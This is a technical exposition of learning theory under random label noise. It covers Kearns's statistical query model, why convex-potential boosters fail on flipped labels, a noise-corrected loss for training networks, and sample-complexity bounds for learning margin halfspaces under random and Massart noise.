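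Zhang and colleagues tested BoostNet on parities of two and five out of 50 bits, with a flip rate of 10% and 25,000 training points. It learned the five-bit parity with 50 hidden units, while ordinary backpropagation did no better than guessing. Learning a five-bit parity is much easier than the general problem, because a computer can check all of the roughly 2.1 million ways to choose five bits out of 50.

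### Learning from averages

Angluin and Laird's test for conjunctions uses only averages over many examples, and noise shifts those averages in a known way. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, depends on individual labels. Kearns built a general theory on this difference.

In Kearns's statistical query model, the learner submits a function χ(x, y) with values 0 and 1 and a tolerance τ. It receives the average of χ over the clean distribution, accurate to within τ, and never sees individual examples. For the learner to be efficient, the number of queries and 1/τ must be polynomial, and each χ must be easy to compute. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, at any flip rate below one half.

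To answer a query from noisy examples, split it into a part that ignores the label and a part that depends on it:

χ(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x),

where g(x) = ½[χ(x, 1) + χ(x, −1)] and h(x) = ½[χ(x, 1) − χ(x, −1)]. Noise leaves the average of g unchanged and multiplies the average of y·h(x) by 1 − 2η. The clean average is therefore

E[χ(x, y*)] = E[g(x)] + E[y·h(x)] / (1 − 2η),

and the learner can estimate both terms on the right from noisy data. (Kearns derives an equivalent formula by separating the inputs where the label affects χ from those where it does not.)

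Suppose the officer asks what share of travellers are nervous smugglers. The true answer is 15%, another 5% are nervous but innocent, and η = 0.3. In the noisy records, the share is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%. Here g is ½ for nervous travellers and 0 for everyone else, so its average is 10%. Subtracting this from 12% leaves 2%, the average of y·h(x). Dividing 2% by 0.4 gives 5%, and adding back the 10% gives the true 15%.

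The division also magnifies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2η). Keeping the error within τ takes on the order of 1/(τ²(1 − 2η)²) examples, the same dependence on the flip rate as before. One sample can serve many queries, because the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible queries. If η is unknown, Kearns runs the learner once for each value of η on a fine grid, reusing the same estimates, and keeps the hypothesis that agrees best with fresh noisy examples. Applying the same correction to a training loss instead of a query gives the corrected loss for networks.

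Many standard learners need only small changes to fit this model. To learn a box with sides parallel to the axes, the usual method draws the smallest box around the positive examples, but a single distant negative example flipped to positive can make that box far too large. Kearns instead cuts each axis into intervals and asks what share of the points in each interval are positive. He places the sides of the box where this share first rises clearly above zero.

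Parities are the exception. Kearns proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no efficient statistical query learner exists for them. Over uniformly random inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of h with all 2^d parities add up to at most the average of h², which is at most 1/4. Therefore, at most 1/(4τ²) parities can have a correlation with h above τ. For every other parity, the average of g is a valid answer to the query. With τ = 0.001, one query can rule out at most 250,000 parities, so ruling out most of the parities on 50 bits would take billions of queries.

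Learning from averages is sufficient but not necessary for tolerating random flips. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm learns parities from randomly flipped labels in polynomial time when the secret subset lies within the first log d · log log d bits, even though no statistical query algorithm can learn these parities efficiently.

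## Why boosting fails on flipped labels, and how a corrected loss recovers the network

When labels are flipped at random, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on them is still the most accurate one. But AdaBoost, and therefore BoostNet, works by lowering the exponential loss, and a classifier that minimizes this loss on flipped labels can be useless. Long and Servedio (2008) proved this for a whole family of boosting methods in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, using only four points. Zhang and colleagues therefore first learn a different kind of classifier, using a loss that corrects for the flips, and then train BoostNet on that classifier's predictions instead of the flipped labels.

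### Four points that defeat AdaBoost

The four points lie in the plane, and all have the label +1. Long and Servedio call the point at (1, 0) the large-margin example, the point at (γ, 5γ) the puller, and the two points at (γ, −γ) the penalisers. The booster's base classifiers are the two coordinates, so it can only produce linear functions ax₁ + bx₂. The weights a = 1 and b = 0 classify every point correctly with margin at least γ.

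Suppose noise flips each label with probability 0.1. If the function's output at a point is z, the point's expected exponential loss is 0.9e^(−z) + 0.1e^z. This is lowest at z = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, and rises beyond that because a large output incurs a large loss when the label is flipped. For γ = 0.05, the weights that minimize the total loss are near (1.27, 2.01). The table compares them with the best weights that ignore the second coordinate.

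| Example | Output at (1.28, 0) | Loss | Output at (1.27, 2.01) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1.28 | 0.610 | 1.27 | 0.609 |
| Puller | 0.064 | 0.951 | 0.566 | 0.687 |
| Each penaliser | 0.064 | 0.951 | −0.037 | 1.030 |
| Total | | 3.46 | | 3.36 |

The large-margin example's output is a, so raising a much above 1.10 would add too much to that example's loss. At that value, the first coordinate gives the other three points outputs of only about 0.06. Larger outputs would lower their losses, and b is the only weight left to adjust. Raising b by 1 adds 0.25 to the puller's output and subtracts 0.05 from each penaliser's. As b increases, the total loss is still falling when the penalisers' outputs drop below zero, so the minimiser gets half of the true labels wrong.

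With unflipped labels, nothing limits the size of a, and scaling up (1, 0) drives the loss to zero. But at γ = 0.05, a flip rate of only 1% is enough to make the minimiser fail, and at a flip rate of 10% it fails for every γ below about 0.074.

The theorem covers every convex potential. This is a convex loss that depends only on y·f(x), has a continuous derivative, never increases, has a negative slope at zero and tends to zero as y·f(x) grows. Examples include the exponential loss and the logistic loss used by LogitBoost. For any convex potential and any flip rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, there is a γ for which the minimiser misclassifies both penalisers. Since γ may depend on the loss and the flip rate, the theorem leaves open whether such boosters can tolerate flip rates that are small enough relative to γ.

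Long and Servedio (2010) showed in the journal version of their paper that two standard remedies do not help. One is to stop boosting early. If we rotate the four points until the minimiser lies on a coordinate axis, the booster reaches it in the first round, so there is no better classifier to stop at.

The other remedy, fixing a limit on the total weight in advance, fails on a different data set. This one has positive points at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), with the first slightly more common. If γ is small enough, every output within the limit is close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Raising the output of a correctly classified point then lowers the loss about as much as raising the output of a misclassified point by the same amount. The booster therefore puts all its weight on the first coordinate and misclassifies (−γ, 2γ), even when no labels are flipped.

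The base classifiers in these proofs output real numbers, so Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with 21 features that only take the values +1 and −1. They built 100 data sets of 4,000 examples, in which examples played the same three roles, and flipped 10% of the labels. A plain majority vote of the features gets every true label right, so it disagrees only with the flipped ones. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly on misclassified examples.

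BoostNet can create new hidden units, so a theorem about two fixed base classifiers does not directly apply to it. BoostNet's guarantee still fails, because no network in N_m separates the flipped labels. Its reweighting also favours flipped examples. If the running sum has the correct sign and size c at every input, a flipped example has e^(2c) times the weight of an intact one. When c reaches ½ ln((1 − η)/η), which is 1.10 for η = 0.1, the flipped examples make up half of the total weight on average. The reweighted labels then carry no information about the true ones, and a weak learner can find an edge only by memorising flips.

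### Is the linear model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the linear functions, not from convex losses or boosting. An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), describes ModaBoost, an algorithm that can boost several kinds of model with the same losses. On the four points, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible predictions despite the flips, but linear functions still fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small.

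A tree is robust to random label flips here because the sign of its prediction at a leaf depends only on whether most of the labels there are positive. The flips move the expected share of positive labels towards one half but never past it. On Long and Servedio's data, a tree with a single leaf is enough because every true label is positive.

That last part is specific to this data set. We could add, for each point x, the point −x with the label −1. Doing so would not change the average loss of any linear function, so the booster would fail as before, but a constant prediction would now be wrong half the time. A tree would then need one split, on the sign of the first coordinate.

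Long and Servedio explain the failure in much the same way. If the learner could choose any function, it could give every point the same moderate output, and every flipped label would add the same amount to the loss. A linear function cannot do this, because the first coordinate of the large-margin example is 20 times as large as that of the other points when γ is 0.05.

Richer models need more training examples, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. Mansour and colleagues do not address this, since their analysis assumes that the training set covers the whole domain. Richer models are also unnecessary here, because a linear function trained with a suitable convex loss classifies all four points correctly even when the labels are flipped, as the corrected loss below shows.

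### Boosters that tolerate flips

Some boosters tolerate random flips with any suitable weak learner. Kalai and Servedio's algorithm, and a later one by Long and Servedio, build a branching program, a kind of flow chart in which each node applies one weak predictor and uses its answer to choose the next node. According to Long and Servedio, after a number of stages polynomial in 1/γ and log(1/ε), such a program predicts at least a fraction 1 − η − ε of the true labels correctly. For η below 1/4 and small enough ε, this fraction is above 3/4, so the program classifies all four points correctly.

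Kalai and Servedio also proved that no efficient black-box booster can guarantee an accuracy above 1 − η on the true labels. A black-box booster gets information about the target class only from the weak learner's outputs.

The customs officer's problem illustrates the cause of this ceiling. Suppose 8% of travellers are smugglers and 10% of searches give the wrong result. Then 7.2% of all travellers are smugglers correctly recorded as such, and 9.2% are innocent people wrongly recorded as smugglers. Even if the booster gives the weak learner only travellers recorded as smugglers, 56% of them are innocent. The rule "everyone is innocent" therefore always beats guessing on the true labels, and the weak learner can return it every time. If the booster cannot identify smugglers without help, its clean error stays at 8%. The same can happen whenever the share of smugglers is below η.

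*Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) requires more of the weak learner. In its setting, the flip rate can vary between inputs but never exceeds η. The weak learner must beat guessing on the observed labels by a fixed advantage whenever all flip rates in the reweighted data are below 1/2 − α. The paper's algorithm, Massart-Boost, then reaches an error of η + ε on the observed labels, where ε must be larger than about 8ηα.

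The main difficulty is keeping the reweighted flip rates below one half. Massart-Boost gives weight 1 to an example that its running sum G misclassifies, and weight e^(−|G|) to one that it classifies correctly. When |G| exceeds ln((1 − η)/η), or 2.2 for η = 0.1, flipped labels can outweigh true ones at that input. Massart-Boost withholds an input from the weak learner shortly before |G| reaches this threshold, whichever label the input has. If the running sum makes too many mistakes on the withheld inputs, the algorithm reduces |G| on them and returns them to the weak learner.

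When every label has the same flip rate η, a noisy error of η + ε means a clean error of ε/(1 − 2η), which can be far below η. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Servedio's ceiling because the weak learner is stronger. If the booster counts every traveller recorded as a smuggler six times, the rule "everyone is innocent" disagrees with 54% of the reweighted records, so the stronger weak learner has to find a better rule. In these records, the flip rate is 40% for innocent travellers and below 2% for smugglers. A weak learner designed for a uniform flip rate may fail with such unequal rates.

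Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that when flip rates vary between inputs, the best noisy error that any efficient black-box booster can guarantee is about η, even if the average flip rate is far below η. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography depends on them.

### A loss that cancels the flips

Zhang and colleagues' result for flipped labels, Corollary 1, starts from a loss with the flip rate and the margin built into it. Let t = −y·g(x), where y is the observed label, so that t is negative when the prediction agrees with the label. The loss consists of two straight lines that meet at t = −γ:

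φ(t) = −2η/(1 − 2η) + (t + γ) / ((1 − 2η)γ) for t > −γ,

φ(t) = −2η/(1 − 2η) + η(t + γ) / ((1 − η)(1 − 2η)γ) for t ≤ −γ.

To see what φ measures, average it over the flip. If t is now computed with the true label, the learner sees t with probability 1 − η and −t with probability η. The expected loss is

ψ(t) = (1 − η)φ(t) + ηφ(−t).

Suppose η = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. If the prediction has a margin of exactly γ on the true label, then t = −γ. The loss is −1.5 when the label is intact and 3.5 when it is flipped, so the average loss is 0.7 × (−1.5) + 0.3 × 3.5 = 0. In general, ψ has three parts.

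- Between −γ and γ, both terms are on the steeper line, and they add up to ψ(t) = 1 + t/γ. This is 0 at −γ and 1 at zero.
- Below −γ, the first term contributes a slope of η/((1 − 2η)γ) and the second contributes the same slope with the opposite sign. They cancel, so ψ stays at 0.
- Above γ, the slope is ((1 − η)² − η²)/((1 − η)(1 − 2η)γ), which simplifies to 1/((1 − η)γ).

The printed proof has a plus sign where the last slope should have a minus sign, which gives 20.7 instead of 14.3 in the example. The error is harmless because the proof requires only that ψ is zero at margin γ or more and at least 1 for every mistake.

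Because of these two properties, a network that separates the true labels with margin γ has zero expected φ-loss on the flipped labels, and any other function's clean error is at most its expected φ-loss on those labels. A learner can therefore bound its clean error using only flipped labels.

The slope of ψ increases at γ, which is what makes φ convex. A more obvious choice for the loss on true labels would be the hinge max(0, 1 + t/γ), which continues with slope 1/γ. van Rooyen and colleagues restate a general recipe by Natarajan and colleagues, which turns any loss ℓ into one with the same average on flipped labels:

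[(1 − η)ℓ(t) − ηℓ(−t)] / (1 − 2η).

Applying the recipe to the hinge in the example gives a function with slopes 7.5, 25 and 17.5, in that order. This function is not convex, because its slope falls from 25 to 17.5 at γ. Applying the recipe to ψ instead gives φ, whose slopes are 10.7 and 25.

For any η below one half, both slopes of φ are positive, and the slope to the right of −γ is (1 − η)/η times the slope to the left. That ratio is above 1, so φ is convex. At one half, φ is undefined. Above one half, the formula again gives a convex loss, but it falls as t rises, so minimising it amounts to reversing the labels first.

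The steeper slope, 1/((1 − 2η)γ), makes the expected loss harder to estimate from a finite sample. For γ = 0.1, the slope is 10 without flips, 25 at η = 0.3 and 500 at η = 0.49. A standard bound on the number of examples needed grows with the square of this slope, which again gives the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

### Comparison with the unhinged loss

On the four points, the corrected loss succeeds with a linear function. For η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the weights (1, 0) give the large-margin example an output of 1. Its corrected loss is then 26 if the label is flipped and −2.89 if it is intact. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, these contribute 2.6 and −2.6 to the average loss and cancel exactly. They cannot cancel under a convex potential, because it is never negative, so a larger output on intact labels can reduce the loss by only a limited amount.

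The 2008 theorem does not apply to the corrected loss φ. It requires a loss that tends to zero as y·f(x) grows, whereas φ decreases without bound. In the theorem, γ is also chosen after the loss is fixed, but φ is built for a given γ. Every linear function with zero expected φ-loss, such as (1, 0), classifies all four points correctly with margin at least γ.

van Rooyen and colleagues had found a simpler loss that is also unbounded below. Their unhinged loss, 1 − y·f(x), is the hinge loss without the bend. Noise multiplies the average of y·f(x) by 1 − 2η, so it changes the scale of the problem but not the minimiser, and the learner doesn't need to know η. They proved that, up to scaling and added constants, this is the only convex loss that orders all predictors in the same way with and without flips, including predictors that choose their outputs at random.

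The weights need a fixed bound, because otherwise the loss has no minimum. For a linear function, the weight vector that minimises the loss within this bound points in the direction of the average of y·x. When the two classes are equally common, the function's decision boundary is parallel to the one halfway between the class averages.

*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that a classifier can be unaffected by flipped labels and still be inaccurate. In its example, all the points are positive, with a quarter of the examples at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), and half at (γ, −2γ). The first coordinate again separates the data with margin γ. For γ = 0.05, the average of y·x is about (0.29, 0.20), and a classifier with these weights outputs about −0.006 at (0.05, −0.1), where half of the examples are. The unhinged loss therefore gives an error of 1/2, whether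 or not any labels are flipped.

The table compares four losses on both data sets when γ = 0.05. Each entry is the clean error of the linear function that minimises the loss, or of the functions that approach the minimum.

| Loss | 2008 data, true labels | 2008 data, 10% flipped | 2021 data, true labels | 2021 data, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Square, (1 − y·f(x))² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
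| Unhinged | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Corrected, with η and γ known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Van Rooyen and colleagues list the square loss, another convex loss, as robust for linear functions. In these examples it performs equally badly with and without flipped labels.

The unhinged loss fails for the same reason as the fixed limit on weights. It is linear, so increasing the margin on an easy point reduces the loss as much as the same increase on a misclassified point. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has still done reasonably well on natural data, which they relate to its similarity to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that models each class separately.

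The corrected loss lies between the hinge and the unhinged loss. At η = 0, φ is exactly the hinge max(0, 1 + t/γ). As η approaches one half, the ratio of its two slopes approaches 1, so apart from its scale φ looks more and more like a straight line. At η = 0.49, the slopes differ by only 4%, and the learner has to rely on this slight bend to tell a mistake from a small margin. (A function with two positive slopes is called a leaky ReLU, and some algorithms for noisy halfspaces also use one.)

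### A kernel class that contains the networks

Training a network is a non-convex problem even with a convex loss, because the network's output is not linear in its weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore use their companion paper's improper learner, which searches a larger class of functions where the problem is convex.

The case of two layers shows the idea. The learner uses the kernel

K(x, x′) = 1/(2 − ⟨x, x′⟩) = 1/2 + ⟨x, x′⟩/4 + ⟨x, x′⟩²/8 + …

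This is the inner product of two infinitely long feature vectors, one built from x and the other from x′. Each vector contains every product of the input's coordinates, with products of j coordinates multiplied by 2^(−(j+1)/2). If the inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, the feature vectors do too.

Suppose the activation has the power series σ(z) = Σ β_j z^j. A hidden unit σ(⟨w, x⟩) is then a sum of products of the coordinates of x, so it is linear in the features. Its weight vector in the feature space has squared length

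Σ 2^(j+1) β_j² ‖w‖^(2j).

If this sum is finite, every network in N_2 is a linear function of the features, with a weight vector of bounded length. The learner minimises φ over all linear functions within that bound, which is a convex problem. The best solution on n examples has the form Σ c_i K(x_i, x), so the learner only has to find n coefficients. For deeper networks, the learner applies the same construction once per hidden layer, with the previous kernel in place of the inner product.

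The activations are restricted because this sum must be finite. The coefficients of erf's power series shrink factorially, so its sum is finite for weights of any length. (The slope of erf at zero is 1.13, so its input must be scaled by √π/2 to satisfy the 1-Lipschitz condition.) Zhang and colleagues used tanh in their own experiment, but it does not qualify because its sum diverges once ‖w‖ exceeds about 1.1. Clipping and the ReLU have no suitable power series.

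With the rescaled erf, a hidden unit's weight vector in the feature space has length at most 2.3 when the weight bound B is 1, but this limit rises to about ten million when B is 3.5. The running time is polynomial only because B and the depth are treated as constants.

### From the kernel classifier back to a network

The whole procedure has three steps.

1. Use the noisy examples to find a kernel function g whose expected φ-loss is within τ of the lowest in N_m. This succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ/3.
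2. Draw n fresh inputs, ignore their observed labels, and label each input with the sign of g.
3. Run BoostNet on these n examples.

Since the separating network has expected φ-loss zero, g has loss at most τ, and so clean error at most τ. With τ = δ/(3n), the probability that g mislabels any of the n fresh inputs is at most δ/3. If it mislabels none, BoostNet receives true labels that some network separates with margin γ, so BoostNet's guarantee for separable data applies. That guarantee fails with probability at most δ/3 if n is large enough, so the total probability of failure is at most δ.

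The kernel classifier g must be extremely accurate because BoostNet's guarantee does not allow even one wrong label. In the earlier example with two layers, B = 1 and γ = 0.1, BoostNet needed about 84 million examples for a clean error of 0.05 with δ = 0.05, so g must have an error of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The number of examples in a standard Rademacher bound grows like 1/τ², which gives roughly 10²³ noisy examples at η = 0.3, ignoring constant factors.

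By the same estimate, the kernel classifier alone would need about 1.3 million examples to reach a clean error of 0.05. If any accurate predictor will do, the procedure can stop after step 1. The other two steps only turn the predictor into a network, which makes the learner proper.

The algorithm in Corollary 1 can reach a clean error far below η without contradicting the ceiling for black-box boosters, which applies to boosters that get information about the target only through a weak learner. The kernel learner also uses the weight bounds of N_m and the power series of its activation, which let it remove the flips before boosting begins. In the officer's example, it would recognise smugglers directly, provided a network separates them from other travellers with a margin.

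### Which conditions are essential

Corollary 1 requires Euclidean norms because the kernel depends on inner products of inputs. The learner also has to know η and γ, since both appear in φ.

A lower bound on γ is enough, because a network with margin γ also has every smaller margin. Using a lower bound of γ/2 doubles the slopes of φ, which quadruples the standard bound on the number of examples needed.

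An error in η does more harm. If the learner assumes too low a flip rate, the averaged loss rises beyond margin γ instead of staying at zero, which penalizes large outputs, as with the exponential loss. If it assumes too high a rate, the averaged loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the learner can offset mistakes on some points with larger margins on others, as with the unhinged loss.

If η is unknown, the learner can try every value on a fine grid, as Kearns does. Because the outputs are bounded, a small error in η changes the expected loss only slightly, so a grid of polynomial size is enough.

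Repeating the whole procedure also removes the polynomial dependence on 1/δ, which arises because τ must shrink in proportion to δ and the kernel learner needs a number of examples polynomial in 1/τ. The learner can instead set δ to 1/2 in each run, repeat the procedure ten times on new data, and use fresh noisy examples to choose one of the ten networks, so the output is still a network in N_m. The probability that all ten runs fail is below one in a thousand, and each further run halves this bound. To bring it below a target δ, the learner needs a number of runs that grows only like log(1/δ).

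## What label flips cost when the target is a single halfspace

The example counts for networks in the previous section are too loose to show how many extra examples the flips require. For a one-layer network, or halfspace, the upper and lower bounds are much closer together. In this section the target's weight vector w* and all inputs have length 1, and |⟨w*, x⟩| is at least γ for every input x.

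### The Perceptron on clean labels

Rosenblatt's Perceptron, from 1958, starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. It changes w only when the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ is wrong, and then adds yx to it. Each mistake raises ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least γ. It raises ‖w‖² by at most 1, because y⟨w, x⟩ is not positive at a mistake. After M mistakes,

Mγ ≤ ⟨w, w*⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M,

so M is at most 1/γ². At γ = 0.1 the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees.

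Suppose we run the Perceptron on n fresh examples and pick one of its n successive weight vectors at random. The expected errors of these vectors sum to the expected number of mistakes, which is at most 1/γ², so the vector we pick has expected error at most 1/(γ²n). About 1/(γ²ε) examples are therefore enough for expected error ε. Every learner needs this many, up to a constant factor, unless d is smaller than about 1/γ².

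### What flips cost in principle

Suppose labels are flipped at random with rate η, and the noisy error exceeds η by ε, so the clean error is ε/(1 − 2η). In their 2023 work on margin halfspaces, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a result of Massart and Nédélec to show that about 1/((1 − 2η)γ²ε) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed flip rate, this is nearly the number of examples the Perceptron needs.

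The halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels achieves this kind of rate for the same reason the customs officer's best rule does. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) shows that, without a margin, this halfspace's clean error after n examples is at most about (d + ln(1/δ))/((1 − 2η)²n), up to logarithmic factors.

Nobody knows how to find that halfspace in polynomial time. The Perceptron is fast, but its analysis fails when labels are flipped. w* disagrees with every flipped label, so an update on a flipped example can lower ⟨w, w*⟩ by as much as 1, while an update on a correctly labeled example may raise it by only γ. Bylander adapted the Perceptron to random flips in 1994, but his algorithm and all later polynomial-time ones need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

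### Descent with the leaky-ReLU subgradient

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, where the best earlier bound was 1/(γ⁴ε²). It uses the vector

g(w) = ½[(1 − 2η) · sign(⟨w, x⟩) − y] · x,

which is a subgradient of a leaky-ReLU loss (a subgradient is a gradient that also exists at the bend). Each step subtracts a small multiple of the average of g(w) over the sample. If w is then longer than 1, the algorithm shortens it to length 1.

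In effect, every example pushes w towards its label. The push has size 1 − η if the label disagrees with the prediction and η if it agrees. At η = 0, only mistakes move w, as in the Perceptron. Suppose η = 0.3 and w classifies x correctly. With probability 0.7 the label is intact and pushes w by 0.3 in the right direction, and with probability 0.3 it is flipped and pushes w by 0.7 in the wrong direction, so the average push is zero. If w misclassifies x, the average push is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.4 in the right direction, which equals 1 − 2η.

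The proof rests on an identity that holds for every single example, flipped or not. If w and w* disagree about x, then

⟨g(w) − g(w*), w − w*⟩ = (1 − 2η)(|⟨w, x⟩| + |⟨w*, x⟩|),

and if they agree, the left-hand side is zero. The label drops out because it appears in both g(w) and g(w*). Thanks to the margin, each disagreement contributes at least (1 − 2η)γ, so an upper bound on the average of the left-hand side also bounds the rate of disagreement.

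Let ḡ be the average of g over the n examples. The standard analysis of projected descent bounds the average of ⟨ḡ(w), w − w*⟩ over T steps by about 2(1 − η)/√T. Subtracting the part that involves ḡ(w*) shows that at least one of the vectors disagrees with w* on at most a fraction

[2(1 − η)/√T + 2‖ḡ(w*)‖] / ((1 − 2η)γ)

of the sample. More steps shrink the first term, but only more examples shrink the second. At w* the pushes cancel in expectation, but in a finite sample ḡ(w*) still has a typical length of √(η(1 − η)/n). Making this small compared with γε takes about η/(γ²ε²) examples, and this is where the square of 1/ε comes from.

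Generalizing from the sample to new points adds a term of about d/ε, and a random projection like the one behind Algorithm 1 replaces d with about 1/γ². When η is no larger than about ε, the total is therefore again the Perceptron's 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithmic factors. Finally, the algorithm tests its vectors on fresh examples and chooses one.

### Instances that are hard for efficient learners

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that the 1/ε² dependence is unavoidable. They prove that a statistical query algorithm, which uses only approximate averages over the data, needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of 1/γ or at least one query so precise that estimating its answer takes about 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²) examples.

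In the hard instances, each input is a uniformly random list of d signs, rescaled to length 1, with d about 1/(2γ). The target labels an input x positive if ⟨v, x⟩ exceeds a threshold, where v is a secret list of d signs. The threshold is so high that only a fraction 2ε of inputs are positive. Noise then flips a third of the labels. At ε = 0.001, only about one in 250 of the examples labelled positive is truly positive.

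A learner with unlimited time could test every candidate v on the few inputs above its threshold. About a third of the labels on those inputs are positive for a very different candidate, compared with two thirds for the right one. On the order of d such inputs are enough to choose among all 2^d candidates, so about d/ε examples are enough in total.

An algorithm learns much less from averages. Exponentially many choices of v are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the rules for any two of them are almost independent, with a covariance of about ε²/√d. One query can therefore detect only a few of these candidates unless its tolerance is below about ε/d^(1/4). Estimating an average that precisely takes about √d/ε² examples, or 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²).

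The same bound holds for low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial of the data and compare it with a threshold. Neither result rules out every polynomial-time algorithm. Gaussian elimination efficiently learns parities from noiseless labels, although no statistical query algorithm can. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether their bound follows from a standard hardness assumption.

The table gives the resulting numbers at γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the flip rate.

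| Number of examples | Formula | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough in principle | 1/(γ²ε) | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Lower bound for statistical query algorithms | 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²) | 1,300 | 3.2 million |
| Conjectured lower bound | 1/(γε²) | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Leaky-ReLU descent | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 | 100 million |

At ε = 0.001, efficient statistical query learners need at least 30 times as many examples as are enough in principle, and the known algorithm uses about 30 times this lower bound. The lower bound exceeds the number of examples that any learner needs only when ε is below about γ^(3/2), which is 0.03 here, so it adds nothing at ε = 0.05.

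The same research group conjectured the bound. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* that they believed adapting their Gaussian construction would prove it. Some later work cites 1/(γε²) as if it were established.

### The role of the rare class

In the Gaussian setting, the gap depends on p, the share of inputs in the target's rarer class. About d/ε examples are enough in principle. The efficient algorithm in the Gaussian paper uses about d/ε + d/max(p, ε)², and the paper's lower bound for statistical query algorithms is about √d/max(p, ε)². When the classes are balanced, the second term of the algorithm's count is negligible and there is no gap. Most Gaussian inputs lie at least about 1/√d from the boundary, relative to their length, although they have no strict margin. With γ = 1/√d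 and p = ε, the lower bound becomes the conjectured 1/(γε²).

A margin alone doesn't remove the problem, because one class can still be very rare. Requiring the boundary to pass through the origin doesn't help either, since an extra constant coordinate can serve as the threshold.

Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, traced the gap to the flips being uniform. Their estimator averages the inputs that carry the rarer label. With clean labels, these inputs all lie beyond a distant boundary, so their average points almost straight at it. Uniform flips dilute this average with many mislabelled inputs from the bulk of the data. If the flips are instead concentrated near the boundary, the mislabelled inputs also lie in roughly the right direction. The estimator then needs only about d/p examples, even if labels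 at the boundary are almost random, provided the flip rate falls steadily with distance from it.

This suggests learning in two stages. The learner first finds an approximate direction from labels whose errors cluster near the boundary, such as those of careful annotators, and then refines it using uniformly flipped labels. With d = 1,000 and p and ε both 0.001, the first stage takes about a million examples and the second about two million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best known algorithm that uses only uniformly flipped labels needs about a billion. The two-stage method is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to learners that see only uniformly flipped labels.

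### Flip rates that vary between inputs

Under Massart noise, each input x has its own unknown flip rate η(x), which is at most η. The target's error on the noisy labels, opt, is the average of η(x) and can be far below η. For example, if searches give the wrong result 30% of the time for 1% of travellers and never for the rest, opt is 0.3% while η is 30%.

In principle, a learner can reach noisy error opt + ε with about as many examples as it needs under random flips. The best guarantee for polynomial-time algorithms is η + ε. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better. In the example, a classifier can meet this guarantee and still be wrong about almost 30% of travellers, even though 99% of travellers have perfectly reliable labels.

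Lower flip rates give the learner more information, yet they upset leaky-ReLU descent. The loss behind it equals

(1 − η) · |⟨w, x⟩| on a mistake and −η · |⟨w, x⟩| otherwise.

With a uniform flip rate, a correctly classified point contributes zero to the loss on average. If its flip rate is below η, it contributes a negative amount that grows with |⟨w, x⟩|, so large outputs on such points can offset mistakes near the boundary. Dividing the loss by |⟨w, x⟩| would fix this by making it count mistakes, but the resulting loss is not convex.

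Diakonikolas and Zarifis divide by max(|⟨v, x⟩|, γ/2) instead, where v is the current weight vector. They hold v fixed while computing the gradient, so the loss is convex at each step. At w = v, this loss still counts mistakes, except at points very close to the boundary of v. The lower limit γ/2 keeps those points from receiving very large weights.

Write G(w) for g(w) divided by max(|⟨w, x⟩|, γ/2). For every w,

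average of ⟨G(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ noisy error of w − η.

To see this, fix an input x. If |⟨w, x⟩| is at least γ/2, the w part of the inner product averages exactly the error at x minus η, and the w* part only adds to it. If |⟨w, x⟩| is smaller, the w part may average less than this, but |⟨w*, x⟩| is at least γ, so the w* part makes up the difference. While the noisy error is above η + ε, the steps therefore have, on average, a component towards w*. Each G(w) has length at most 2/γ, so a single pass over n examples reduces the average excess error to about 1/(γ√n), and about 1/(γ²ε²) examples are enough to reduce it to ε.

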